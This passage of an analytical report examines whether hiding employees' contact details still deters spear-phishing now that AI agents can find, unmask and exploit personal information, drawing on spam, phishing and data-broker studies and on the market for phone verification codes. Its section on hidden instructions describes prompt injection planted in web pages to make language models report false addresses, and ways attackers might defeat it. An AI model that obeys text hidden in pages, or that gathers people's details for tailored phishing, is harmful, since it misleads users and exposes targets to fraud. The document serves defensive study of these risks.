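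These measures hide who the staff are, but strangers can still write to them. A role address may save the phisher some work, since anything sent to accounts@ goes straight to the people who pay invoices. The NCSC describes an attack on a financial company with about 4,000 employees that shows how little personal detail an attacker may need. The company received 1,800 malware emails disguised as urgent invoices. The emails contained no personal information, but invoices were relevant to some recipients' jobs. A filter stopped 1,750 of them, and staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that got through. The malware failed to run on 13 of the 14 devices because their software was up to date, and the company cleaned the last one within hours. This was only one attack, and the company contained it through filtering, reporting and maintenance.

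Staff publish details about themselves too. The NCSC recommends that organisations explain the risks and write a policy on their "digital footprint", the information about a person or organisation that anyone can find online. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) offers material for this purpose. *My Digital Footprint* (2015), its short guide for employees, tells them to review what work and personal data about them is online, to delete it or ask for its removal, and to check what other people post about them. The NPSA's *Be vigilant online* suggests asking whether each detail is necessary and whether it reveals a routine that an adversary could use.

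The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Tips to help you identify the most common phishing attacks* says the goal is not to remove employees' online presence entirely. That seems right, since people find jobs and customers through their public profiles. But even if an employer deletes every job title from its own website, most of them will still be on a networking site.

An organisation can check how well these measures are working. The Home Office's *Controlling Your Exposure* (2020) recommends that UK government departments commission an outside assessment of their digital footprint at least once a year to see how it changes. If the assessors also timed their searches, the department could see how much time each removal of contact details would add to an attacker's search.

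The first layer of the NCSC's advice also includes restricting an actuator, the use of the organisation's own name as a sender. Three standards, DMARC, SPF and DKIM, let a receiving mail server check whether an email that appears to come from a company's domain really does. With these in place, a phisher can't easily send an email from the finance director's exact address, but can still register a domain that looks similar.

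### Experiments with published addresses

The best experiments on hiding addresses are about twenty years old and concern spam. For *Why Am I Getting All This Spam?* (2003), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, created more than 250 email addresses in the summer of 2002, used each in only one place and waited six months. The addresses received 8,842 spam messages, over 97 percent of which went to addresses on public web pages.

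The Center took some of the addresses down after two weeks and left others up for the full six months:

| Website | Spam to addresses left up | Spam to addresses taken down |
|---|---|---|
| GetNetWise | 6,035 | 894 |
| The Center's own site | 1,176 | 260 |
| ConsumerPrivacyGuide | 200 | 44 |

The right-hand column includes messages that arrived during the two weeks the addresses were online. Months after their removal, these addresses still received two or three messages on some days, compared with 30 or more for addresses still on the web. The Center for Democracy & Technology concluded that harvested addresses have a short "shelf life". Presumably many spammers kept collecting fresh addresses from the web instead of relying on old lists.

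It also tested masking, which means writing an address so that people can understand it but simple software can't, as in "example at domain dot com". The masked addresses received no spam.

In 2005, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran a similar test. They created 150 email accounts, 50 with no spam filter and the rest split between two providers that filtered spam. They posted the addresses at 50 online locations, including websites, message boards, blogs and chat rooms, and counted the spam for five weeks. The unfiltered accounts received 8,885 messages. One provider's filter blocked 86.4 percent of the spam and the other's blocked 95.2 percent.

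For the masking test, the staff put four masked addresses next to four plain ones. ClickZ's *Harvesters Still at Work But Spam More Manageable* reports that the plain addresses received 6,416 messages and the masked ones received one, so masking did better than either filter. But that one message suggests that someone had already found a way around masking. *FTC Touts Anti-Spam Technologies* (Carlson, 2005) reports the FTC's observation that at least one harvesting program seemed to have turned "at" and "dot" back into symbols.

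Carlson also reports that 99.6 percent of the spam to unfiltered accounts went to addresses on web pages, and almost none to those on blogs and message boards. This doesn't show that spammers ignored blogs and message boards, because some operators removed the addresses almost at once or masked them automatically. According to ClickZ, the FTC warned that operators of the popular forums it had chosen might be more vigilant than others. If so, the forum results are further evidence that prompt removal works. An appendix to the FTC's *Spam Summit* (2007) records that when FTC staff repeated the harvesting study two years later, the unfiltered accounts received 3,045 messages in five weeks. The staff did not repeat the masking test.

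Four addresses are a small sample, but a result of 6,416 to one is hard to attribute to chance. It is difficult to apply to spear-phishing, though, because of how the study was designed. *Web Sites Provide Rich Harvest for Spammers* (ASIS International, 2006) explains that the FTC gave its addresses the same colour as the page background so that human visitors couldn't see them. This was sensible for a study of harvesting software, but it excluded attackers who read a company's staff page with a particular person in mind. Such an attacker can decode "jane dot smith at" immediately, and so can a language model. Spammers also had little reason to bother with masked addresses when plain ones were plentiful, whereas a spear-phisher who wants to reach one firm's accounts clerk can't switch to an easier address.

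The removal experiment is more relevant, because removing an address from a page hides it from human readers too. But the Center had used each address in only one place, so taking an address down removed the only public copy. Few real addresses have just one public copy. In a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2003, 69 percent of email users said they avoided posting their address on the web, but Pew said many people who had never posted theirs were surprised to find it there anyway.

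### What the Gmail data show about leaks

In *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020) studied 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails that attackers sent to Gmail users between April and August 2020. For each week, they compared people who had received at least one such email, 17 million on average, with a random tenth of those who had received none. To see whose details had leaked, they looked up each address in a collection of over 4 billion stolen credentials. Their statistical model adjusted for country, age, security settings, type of device and how much each person used Gmail.

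The odds of an attack were 5.2 times as high for people whose details had leaked. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 1 percent of people whose details hadn't leaked were attacked in a given week, about 5 percent of those whose details had leaked would be. The figure of 5.2 is an average of weekly results that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.43. The ratio was higher before 20 July, when most of the attacks were phishing, than afterwards, when most were malware. Simoiu and colleagues take this as a sign that phishers in particular get addresses from leaks.

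That is plausible, but the result is a correlation. People whose details have leaked have probably signed up for more online services, and each service is another place from which an address can spread. The model adjusts for how much people use Gmail but not for how many companies have their address. In the same model, the odds of attack were 2.34 times as high for people who had set up a way to recover their account, and 1.34 times as high for those who logged in with a second factor such as a code. Neither setting is likely to attract phishers, so something else about these people must explain most of the difference, and it might also explain part of the difference for leaks.

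The study also provides little evidence about tailored attacks on employees. It covered consumer accounts during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and it counted an email as phishing only if it linked to a page that Google had identified as a phishing page. An email that asked a clerk to pay an invoice, without such a link, would not count. In a typical week, half of the people phishers targeted received only one phishing email.

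In its spam experiments, the Center for Democracy & Technology found that an address soon became much less attractive to spammers once it was off the web. In the Gmail study, Simoiu and colleagues expect leaks to do lasting harm because victims have no good remedy. These views seem to conflict but could both be right, because harvesters that read live web pages lose an address when it is removed, while anyone with a stolen file still has it. Hiding staff details will therefore protect new recruits more than people whose addresses have been in circulation for ten years.

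None of these studies compares companies that hide their staff's contact details with companies that don't, which is the comparison employers would most like to see. A large employer could test this itself by leaving a random half of its new staff out of the public directory for a year and counting the targeted emails each half receives.

### Laws that let people remove their details

Employees' contact details may be for sale even if their employer publishes none. Data brokers collect and sell names, email addresses, phone numbers and other information about people who never gave it to them directly. This matters to employers partly because brokers may have employees' private addresses and numbers, and a phishing email sent to a private account bypasses the employer's filters.

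California's Delete Act lets residents remove themselves from many data brokers' files at once. In January 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened a website for these requests, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), and brokers had to begin processing them on 1 August. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), a person first proves that they live in California, then enters details such as their name, email address and phone number, which the system immediately turns into scrambled codes. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches, so it learns whose records to delete without receiving a readable list of everyone who applied.

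Brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on them within 90 days, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. They must also keep a list of the people who made requests so that they don't collect or sell the same information again. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* points out that a broker that reacquires the information must delete it in the next cycle. This is important because a single deletion would not protect people for long.

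The early numbers are encouraging. White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that 30 percent of registered brokers had started processing requests within a week of the deadline. By the beginning of October, over 550,000 Californians had signed up, about 1.4 percent of the population. For 99 percent of those people, at least one broker had deleted information about them, and for 70 percent, at least 100 brokers had.

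These figures count deletions, though, and a phisher needs only one copy that survives. There are several places to find one:

- **Exempt records.** Brokers may keep information that is publicly available, such as the contents of public records. They may also keep what a person gave them directly.
- **Records that don't match.** CalPrivacy warns that a name alone may not be enough to find someone's record. An employee who enters only a private email address could well leave a record under their work address untouched.
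- **Copies already sold.** The duty to delete falls on brokers, and a customer who bought a list last year still has it.
- **Brokers that break the rules.** In CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), the agency reports that some brokers have given incorrect details when registering, for which the fine is $200 a day. A 2026 conference paper that TechInformed describes found only 9.2 percent of 522 registered brokers fully compliant with the rules on transparency. The researchers also audited how 250 brokers handled requests that people sent to them directly, and 43 percent made it impossible to exercise every right that the law requires.

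The registration rules suggest why this matters for national security. Brokers must declare whether they have shared or sold data in the past year to certain kinds of recipient, including a "foreign actor", defined as China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. An arms manufacturer might reasonably encourage its Californian staff to sign up, but it can do less for staff elsewhere. Even in other states with privacy laws, people have to contact each company separately, and about half of US states have no comprehensive privacy law, according to Hey SoCal's *One request to delete your data from every registered data broker*.

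New Jersey's Daniel's Law is narrower. The state passed it in 2020, after a gunman who had tracked down a federal judge's home killed her son, Daniel Anderl. The law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted home phone numbers. It applies to businesses in general, not only data brokers, and some of those businesses have challenged it in court on free-speech grounds. The law is meant to prevent violence and offers little protection against spear-phishing, because most employees don't qualify and nobody can use it to hide a work email address.

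### What a company cannot hide

A company that takes all the measures above can still have staff whom phishers can find, partly because email addresses are easy to guess. During the Center for Democracy & Technology's experiment, a spammer tried every combination of letters at its domain, beginning with a@, aa@ and aaa@. The Center received 8,506 of these emails before it blocked the sender, almost as many as all the other spam it received in six months. Few if any reached a real account, because the Center had chosen random addresses such as m45k5e@. The Center noted that other spammers guess common surnames with first initials, such as jsmith@, which is how many companies form their addresses. Random addresses would prevent this, but colleagues and customers would struggle to remember them. Each address would also stay secret only until the employee started sending emails, which usually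 have a name, job title and phone number at the bottom.

Suppliers receive many of those emails. They need to know whom to invoice and whom to call, so staff contact details end up in address books that the company doesn't control. Some suppliers also publish details, such as the name of a customer's project manager in a success story on their website. The NCSC advises organisations to be aware of what partners, contractors and suppliers give away about them online. A company can use contracts to limit what suppliers publish, but it can't stop criminals from breaking into a supplier's mailbox.

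Hiding the public directory doesn't help once a criminal has taken over an employee's email account. The criminal can usually open the internal directory, and can read old conversations to learn who approves what and how colleagues write to each other. Anti-spoofing standards don't help either, because emails sent from that account really do come from the company. The NPSA advises people who receive an odd message from someone they know to check with that person by another means.

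Other details are public because the job requires it. Salespeople, recruiters and press officers have to hear from strangers, and may spend much of their time opening attachments from them. The NCSC says that customer-facing departments may receive a lot of unsolicited email, while sophisticated spear-phishers are more interested in staff who manage money, administer computer systems or have access to sensitive information. If the two groups don't overlap, the company can publish the details of the first, hide those of the second and make sure that a press officer's account doesn't have access to anything valuable. The NCSC already recommends limiting privileged access to those who need it.

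The hardest people to protect belong to both groups. A chief executive is a public figure with a lot of authority, and an accounts clerk may have to accept invoices from companies the firm has never dealt with. For them, the NCSC's advice on procedures is more useful than its advice on websites. The NCSC recommends confirming every important email request through a second channel, such as a phone call. A clerk who rings the finance director on a number the firm already has can catch a fake request, however the phisher got the clerk's address.

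## How AI agents find people and their details

In the invented example of a criminal who emails the staff of many companies, hiding contact details stopped the attack only when the one remaining way to find them was a manual search at $5 per person. An AI agent can now do that search, so how much hiding details still adds to an attacker's costs depends on what agents can find, how reliably, and at what price.

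A spear-phisher uses such a search to find a person's address and context about them. The address, which may be an email address, a phone number or a social media account, gives the attacker somewhere to send a message. The context, such as the person's employer, current project or recent holiday, makes the message convincing. An attacker can easily have one without the other. A leaked list may contain millions of addresses and nothing about their owners, while a public Instagram account may reveal a great deal about someone without giving an email address. But an attacker who has an address can search the web for it to find context.

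### Collecting addresses from a university's name

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI models collect contact details when given only a university's name. The models had to list computer science professors at ten leading universities and then find each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but the models tested date from mid-2024.

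They tried the models without web access, with a search engine, and with a search engine plus the ability to open pages and follow links. OpenAI's GPT-4o found more with each addition. Without the web it did badly on offices and phone numbers. Search alone didn't fully solve this, because the search tool returned short extracts that often mixed up the details of several professors. The ability to open pages made the biggest difference for these details. With it, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the following:

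| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors named | 570 | 612 |
| Email addresses | 547 (95.9%) | 579 (94.6%) |
| Offices | 520 (91.2%) | 542 (88.6%) |
| Personal web pages | 443 (77.7%) | 563 (92.0%) |
| Phone numbers | 407 (71.4%) | 382 (62.4%) |

The percentages are shares of the professors each agent had named. They somewhat overstate the agents' accuracy, because Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers matched information on the web. A criminal would not know which answer was right, although they could easily try several email addresses.

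The percentages also leave out professors whom the agents never named. Kim and colleagues don't give the total number of professors, but it must be at least 795, because Claude listed 1,384 names without any web access and 795 of them were correct. With full web access, the Claude agent must therefore have missed at least 23 percent of the professors, and the GPT-4o agent at least 28 percent. The agents were much more accurate than a model working from memory, but they found fewer of the professors.

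Kim and colleagues found that agents that could only search took 9 seconds and spent 2.2 cents, on average, to collect one person's details. Opening whole pages presumably costs more. In the invented example, copying an address from a company's directory cost 2 cents, about the same as the AI search. Even if the search cost ten times as much, the criminal would keep 78 cents of the $1.00 that each target is worth. Closing the directory, preventing inference and removing leaked lists would therefore no longer stop the attack if the address is somewhere on the public web.

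That proviso matters because professors publish far more about themselves than most employees do. Kim and colleagues also had the agents look up the students who worked with 50 of the professors. Only agents that could open pages were useful, since students often had no page of their own or gave few details. The agents found most of the students' names where a professor's site listed them. Claude failed on 10 percent of the sites because it didn't follow links with unclear labels. GPT-4o, another 2024 model, followed them, so confusing websites gave students much less protection from it.

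Searches like these have become easier to run because many ordinary AI assistants now come with the search and browsing tools that Kim and colleagues had to build themselves. In *PIIGuard*, a study of how to protect web pages, Liu, Zha and Chen (2026) assume an attacker who simply asks such an assistant for a reporter's phone number and email address.

### Disguised addresses

Some people disguise their email addresses when they publish them, to make them hard for software to read. In the FTC's 2005 test, writing "at" and "dot" instead of "@" and "." stopped almost all spam. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, tested whether this and other disguises work against language models. They gave ten models several sets of profiles, including 100 invented ones and 100 real pages of professors at four American universities.

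The table shows how often they extracted the right email address from the invented profiles. Pattern search, the older method, looks for text formatted like an email address.

| Protection | Pattern search | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| "AT" and "DOT" for the symbols | 0% | 98% |
| Address behind a "contact me" link | 100% | 99% |
| Address shown as an image | 0% | 100% |
| Placeholders for the person's name | 0% | 81% |
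| Hidden instructions to the model | 99% | 0% |
| Hidden instructions and placeholders | 0% | 0% |

(For the images, Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that can read them.)

Masking email addresses with "AT" and "DOT" completely stopped pattern search but barely hindered GPT-4. On real pages, about a third of the professors had masked their address, and GPT-4 still extracted 97 percent of these correctly. Placeholders such as "firstname.lastname@" worked better, especially against weak models. They cut the success rate of Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, from 59 to 8 percent. But a model only has to fill in the person's name, so this protection has probably weakened as models have improved.

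In 2024, using AI to extract people's details from profiles was only slightly cheaper than paying workers to do it. Liu and colleagues estimate that extracting one detail from one profile cost 0.9 cents with GPT-4 and 1.1 cents with an online worker paid about $2 an hour. Models have become much cheaper since then, and an attacker who uses software doesn't have to recruit anyone.

### Hidden instructions

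The most effective protection in the table relies on a weakness of language models, which often follow instructions they find in documents. The page's owner adds text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs the model to disregard what it has read and gives a false address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and they usually worry about criminals using it to take control of someone else's AI agent.

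Hidden instructions reduced GPT-4's success from 100 percent to zero, but pattern search still found the real address 99 percent of the time. A careful owner would therefore combine the instructions with placeholders. Liu and colleagues also tested seven ways an attacker might try to make the model ignore the hidden text. They concluded that these had limited effect, which seems too optimistic because the most successful one recovered 48 percent of the email addresses with an older Google model. An attacker could also give the model a screenshot of the page, which would not show the hidden text.

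The protection can still work on some newer models. Liu, Zha and Chen hid text in invented news pages that contained a reporter's contact details, and used an automated search to improve the text's wording. When they gave the page's code directly to GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-chat, the protection worked at least 97 percent of the time. The results varied much more when the model had to fetch the page from the live web, or when the attacker had another model clean the page first. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their developers' small models, and a phisher could pay for a stronger one.

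It would be risky to rely on hidden text for long. Liu and colleagues say it works because defending models against prompt injection is an unsolved problem. Developers have strong reasons to solve it, since prompt injection puts their own customers at risk, and once they do, the hidden text will stop protecting anyone's address. Hidden text can also mislead honest visitors. Software that reads pages aloud to blind people may read out the false address, and an AI assistant may give it to a customer who asks how to contact the company.

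Website owners are trying such methods anyway. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a large survey of the web, cites reports of sites that hide instructions apparently meant to confuse, redirect, restrict or detect AI agents. One reason is that agents don't consistently follow the rules sites publish for automated visitors. Kim and colleagues recommend such rules, which can restrain a law-abiding company's agent but not one a criminal has built to ignore them. They also suggest showing automated visitors false details until someone takes a deliberate action, such as clicking a button. This may stop simple software, but their own agents could already find and use buttons.

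### Finding something to write about

*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) was an early demonstration of how cheaply AI can use details about people to tailor phishing emails. Hazell downloaded the Wikipedia pages of the British Members of Parliament elected in 2019, had GPT-3.5 turn each page into a short biography, and generated tailored emails to more than 600 of them, each costing a fraction of a cent. An email that GPT-4 wrote to a Labour member mentioned the member's trade union family and experience in Central Asia. Hazell didn't send the emails, so the study didn't test whether they would have worked. Politicians are also easy to profile because other people have already written their biographies.

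By late 2024, agents could do the research as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, by Fred Heiding and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a GPT-4o agent searched the web for each of 101 volunteers and wrote a profile. It usually stopped after reading two to five sources. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. In another 8 percent the agent found the right person but little information, and in 4 percent it described someone else.

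The volunteers had made this easier by stating their affiliation and field when they signed up, such as "computer science major at Stanford", which helped the agent pick out the right person even when the name was common. They also came from universities and the surrounding areas, where people tend to have a lot about themselves online. An agent given only a name would probably confuse people more often. But a company that publishes its employees' names and job titles gives an attacker similar help. Leaving out the titles makes the search harder and also conceals who can approve payments.

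The experiment tested the use of context. It did not test how hard it is to find addresses, because the volunteers had signed up and the researchers already knew where to write. The AI's emails and the human experts' emails each got 54 percent of recipients to click, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary spam sent to the control group. When humans corrected the AI's emails, the share rose only to 56 percent. Each group had about 25 people, so one extra click adds four percentage points and the two-point difference means little. The human checkers had little to improve. They corrected the research for 8 percent of the emails and the text for 48 percent, and most of the changes to the text were minor.

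*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines how many of a target's posts an attacker needs for spear phishing. The study collected 3,268 posts from a random sample of 200 public Instagram accounts and measured how much new information each additional post added. It concludes that 10 to 15 posts are enough, because most of the new information comes from the first five and very little comes after the tenth.

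This threshold describes when posts become repetitive, and an attacker may need less than that to write a convincing email. In the study, five models wrote 17,916 phishing emails from the posts, and a typical email used only one or two facts about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip. The models made up most of the other names and places. Deleting half of one's posts therefore gives little protection, because one remaining post about a jazz concert is enough for an email offering free tickets.

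The researchers didn't send any of these emails, but showed some to volunteers recruited online, who rated their suspiciousness at 2.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails. The volunteers found the AI's emails slightly less suspicious than a set of legitimate emails. But they were judging emails addressed to someone else, so they could not notice if a message mentioned a friend the recipient didn't have. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026, and newer ones might make fewer such mistakes.

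### What context is worth to a phisher

These click rates don't measure how much hiding context would protect people, because the AI's emails and the control group's spam differed in their writing as well as in what they said about the recipient. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, because they had the same models write phishing emails with and without web search. The models received only an email address for each recipient. Sixty people then read the emails written for them and said what they would do.

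| Recipients | Change in clicks with search, Claude | Change in clicks with search, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | 1.37 times as many | 1.75 times as many |
| Other professionals | No change | 2.49 times as many |

Search helped in three of the four comparisons. A lack of material may explain the exception, since up to 41 percent of the professionals outside universities said that nothing in an email matched them, compared with at most 12 percent of the researchers. But GPT-4o improved most among those same professionals, so this explanation is doubtful. The sample was small, with 33 researchers and 27 other professionals, and people may behave differently with a real inbox than in a survey.

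Phishers may not need very detailed context. The human experts in Heiding's experiment sent everyone in their group the same email, which invited students from any field to join a research project. It did as well as the AI's individually tailored emails because all the recipients were connected with universities. A similar email to a whole company might mention the annual pay review, which requires no research on individual employees. The most successful email in Kim's survey, which 47 percent of participants said they would click, came from a sender outside the recipient's organisation. A company that hides who reports to whom can still be vulnerable to a message like that.

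Heiding and colleagues used their results to estimate an attacker's profit. They assumed the same $136 per successful phish and the same conversion rates as in the calculation of revenue per email earlier. The table shows the profit per hour, after subtracting the average wage the attacker could have earned elsewhere, at the median conversion rate:

| | Ordinary spam | Human experts | AI with human checks | AI alone |
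|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in Russia | –$4.00 | –$2.00 | $36.50 | $94.80 |
| Attacker in the US | –$33.10 | –$31.10 | $7.40 | $65.70 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from saved time, because the model allows 30 minutes for an expert's email and one minute for the AI's. The estimates depend heavily on the conversion rate. At the lowest rate, the automated attacker in the US loses $11.20 an hour, and an attacker in Russia needs 54,123 targets to recover the cost of building the system, compared with 2,859 at the highest rate. Heiding and colleagues add that the profits may not last once people and companies adapt.

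The same model can be used to estimate roughly what hiding context could achieve. Suppose the automated attacker in Russia could learn nothing about its targets and got only the control group's 12 percent click rate. With everything else unchanged, the profit would fall from about $95 an hour to about $15. The attack would still pay better than an average job, so the attacker would probably keep sending emails. But recipients would click on 78 percent fewer of them, and the damage would fall by about as much if the attacker didn't send more to compensate. The real benefit would be smaller, because an AI can write a better generic email than the spam in the control group.

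Hiding addresses can prevent attempts, because even a free and perfectly written email can't be sent without an address. Hiding context, like hiding reporting lines, is mostly a defence against attempts that are still made.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to find. Hazell mentions that the security company Darktrace saw novel social engineering attacks on its customers rise 135 percent between January and February 2023 and attributed the rise to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rise over two months is weak evidence that chatbots caused it, and Darktrace sells protection against such attacks.

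The Instagram study compared its emails with a sample of phishing emails that people had reported to an industry database since September 2023. It classified 3,937 of these as spear-phishing but found personal details in only 8.6 percent of them, compared with 75 to 92 percent of the emails that AI wrote from the posts. The study's definition of spear-phishing must have been loose if so few of the messages were personalised. Even so, it seems many real phishers were not yet using the context available to them. The database may miss the most convincing emails, because people are less likely to report a message that fools them.

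### What AI makes harder to hide

The studies suggest that AI has greatly weakened two ways of hiding information. One is to disguise it, for example by masking an address or showing it as a picture. This worked because simple software couldn't read the disguised address, but language models can.

The other is scattering, which protects people when someone would have to visit many pages and combine the information on them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* provides the strongest evidence that this protection is disappearing. In the study, language models picked out revealing details from anonymous accounts, searched for likely matches and then compared the best candidates. In one test, the models had to link accounts that belonged to the same person in different film discussion groups on Reddit. In another, they had to match the earlier part of a person's Reddit history to the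 later part.

The models correctly matched up to 68 percent of users when 90 percent of their proposed matches were right. The best method without language models matched almost none. With full internet access, an agent could also identify people behind anonymous profiles on the technology forum Hacker News, a task that would take a human investigator hours. An employee who complains anonymously about their company's new payment system may therefore be giving a phisher context for an email about it. A pseudonym still protects some people, since even in the best test the models failed to match about a third of users at that 90 percent level.

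A better agent can search more pages and read them more carefully, but it can't find a phone number that nobody has published. This is why the students in Kim's study were harder to find than their professors. An attacker may be able to do without the missing fact, though. Agents can work out an email address from a name and the company's usual format, and a model can invent a plausible project if it doesn't know the real one. Keeping information unpublished therefore protects people best when the information is hard to guess and the attack requires it. A randomly chosen phone number is harder to guess than an address such as jane.smith@, but withholding it helps only if the attacker has to call.

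AI can also help companies find out what they have published. Heiding and colleagues suggest using their tool to sort the public information about a person by whether it helps that person, an attacker, both or neither. The obvious details to delete are those that help only the attacker. Their automated process cost about 4 cents per person, so running it on a company's 4,000 employees would cost about $160. The company would still have to pay someone to read the results, and should get its employees' agreement before profiling them.

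Information that people can see only after logging in, such as a customer directory or a closed professional group, falls between public and unpublished. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a review published in July 2026, notes that a large group of studies on automated collection covers only English-language sources on the open web. None of them tests encrypted platforms or pages altered to mislead the software. It is therefore unclear how much a login slows down an AI agent. The agent would at least need an account, and many services ask for a phone number to open one.

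## Phone numbers, online accounts and payment services

When a platform asks a new user for a phone number, it texts a code that the user must enter to finish opening the account. The check relies on an ordinary person having only one or two numbers and being unable to get thousands easily. Vendors with thousands of numbers now sell the codes, usually for well under a dollar each. Because they publish their prices, anyone can see what attackers pay and check whether a restriction seems to have raised the price.

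### Why AI-written messages need accounts

A propagandist can make 10,000 AI-written posts look like public opinion by spreading them across thousands of accounts that seem to belong to different people. If the posts all came from one account, readers would see that they had a single source, and the platform could remove them all by closing that account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

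Fraudsters need accounts too. A romance scammer needs dating profiles, and someone who sells goods that don't exist needs a marketplace account. Platforms keep closing such accounts, so fraudsters have to keep opening new ones.

To buy a verification code, the customer picks a platform and a country. The vendor supplies a phone number to sign up with and passes on the code that arrives. Many vendors keep SIM cards, the chips that give a phone its number, in devices called SIM farms, which can hold hundreds of them. Others use virtual numbers from companies that serve businesses. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms now recognise and block them. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* describes another source of codes, malware that intercepts verification texts on Android phones.

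### Tracking the price of a fake account

Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge run the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records the price of codes every day for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) analyses a year of this data, up to July 2025.

COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. It then chose those whose prices and stock a program could read freely and whose codes seemed comparable in quality. The index uses four vendors at a time and keeps others in reserve. The platforms include dating apps, online banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and OpenAI, so someone banned by an AI company can probably use this market to get back in.

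The average prices differed enormously between countries. The last column below multiplies them by 10,000.

| Country | Average price of a code | Codes for 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

These sums hold only if every code works. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one big vendor and over 90 percent with another. They attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers. If vendors charge for failures, 10,000 American accounts would cost about $12,400 at the lower success rate and $2,900 at the higher one. The buyer also has to keep the accounts open, which may be harder than opening them.

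A restriction can raise the cost of a working account without changing the vendor's list price. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, or roughly 4 cents each. They used these to develop software that recognised accounts from the same merchants, and Twitter suspended millions. The merchants kept their prices the same throughout, but 90 percent of the accounts the researchers bought immediately after the suspensions were already suspended on arrival, so a working account cost about 42 cents. Two weeks later, the share had fallen to 50 percent and the cost to about 8 cents.

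### Why codes cost more in Japan

Dek and colleagues attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. This is plausible, since a vendor who needs thousands of cards would have to pay for them and find names to register them under. But a comparison between countries can't show how much either factor matters, because countries also differ in how many people want fake accounts there, how closely mobile operators watch for abuse and how likely the police are to raid a SIM farm.

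Russia fits the explanation poorly. It has long required buyers of SIM cards to show identification, yet its codes were the cheapest of the five. Prices in Malaysia, which also registers SIM cards, are mixed. The news site Malaysiakini (2025) reports that a Malaysian code for X cost 5 cents, half the world average in the Cambridge data, while one for WhatsApp cost $1.42, well above the average of $1.02. Shops and operators evidently vary in how well they enforce identity rules.

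The price of the SIM card probably explains little of the gap in code prices between Britain and Japan. Dek says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. If a vendor sells just 50 codes from each card, a card that costs $10 more adds only 20 cents to the price of a code. A Japanese card would have to cost about $240 more than a British one to account for the whole gap. Either vendors sell far fewer codes per card in Japan, or the trouble of registering the cards matters more than their price.

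A change of law within one country is better evidence. Russia banned the registration of accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended the sale of Russian codes. The ban seems to have removed Russian numbers from the market almost completely, but vendors operating from Russia still sell codes for other countries.

### Accounts that work anywhere

The high price of Japanese verification codes protects people in Japan only if attackers need accounts registered there, and on Facebook they usually don't. Roozenbeek points out that an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing where it was registered. At the average prices above, a propagandist who wants 10,000 accounts to influence Japanese voters could pay $800 for Russian codes instead of $49,300 for Japanese ones.

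Telegram and WhatsApp are different because they tie each account to a phone number that other users can see. A message from a Russian number would look odd to a Japanese voter, so the propagandist has more reason to buy codes for local numbers. This may partly explain why codes for these apps are expensive everywhere, averaging $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, compared with $0.10 for Instagram.

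The researchers tested this explanation with prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The pattern fits a rush to buy local accounts for political campaigns, though it doesn't show who bought them. Dek also notes that states often rely on their own infrastructure, which the index can't measure.

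Those extra costs would stop almost no one. For 10,000 WhatsApp accounts at the world average, a 15 percent rise adds $1,530 to a bill of $10,200. A higher price also doesn't prove that a restriction has worked, because prices can rise when demand grows as well as when supply shrinks. Testing whether it worked would mean comparing the country with similar ones over the same period and checking how many codes vendors still had in stock.

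Platforms could make local accounts matter more by labelling every account with its country of origin, as X has begun to do. Facebook would then work more like Telegram in this respect, and cheap foreign codes would be less useful. But many vendors already offer to get around such labels by routing customers' traffic through mobile networks in another country.

### Britain's ban on SIM farms

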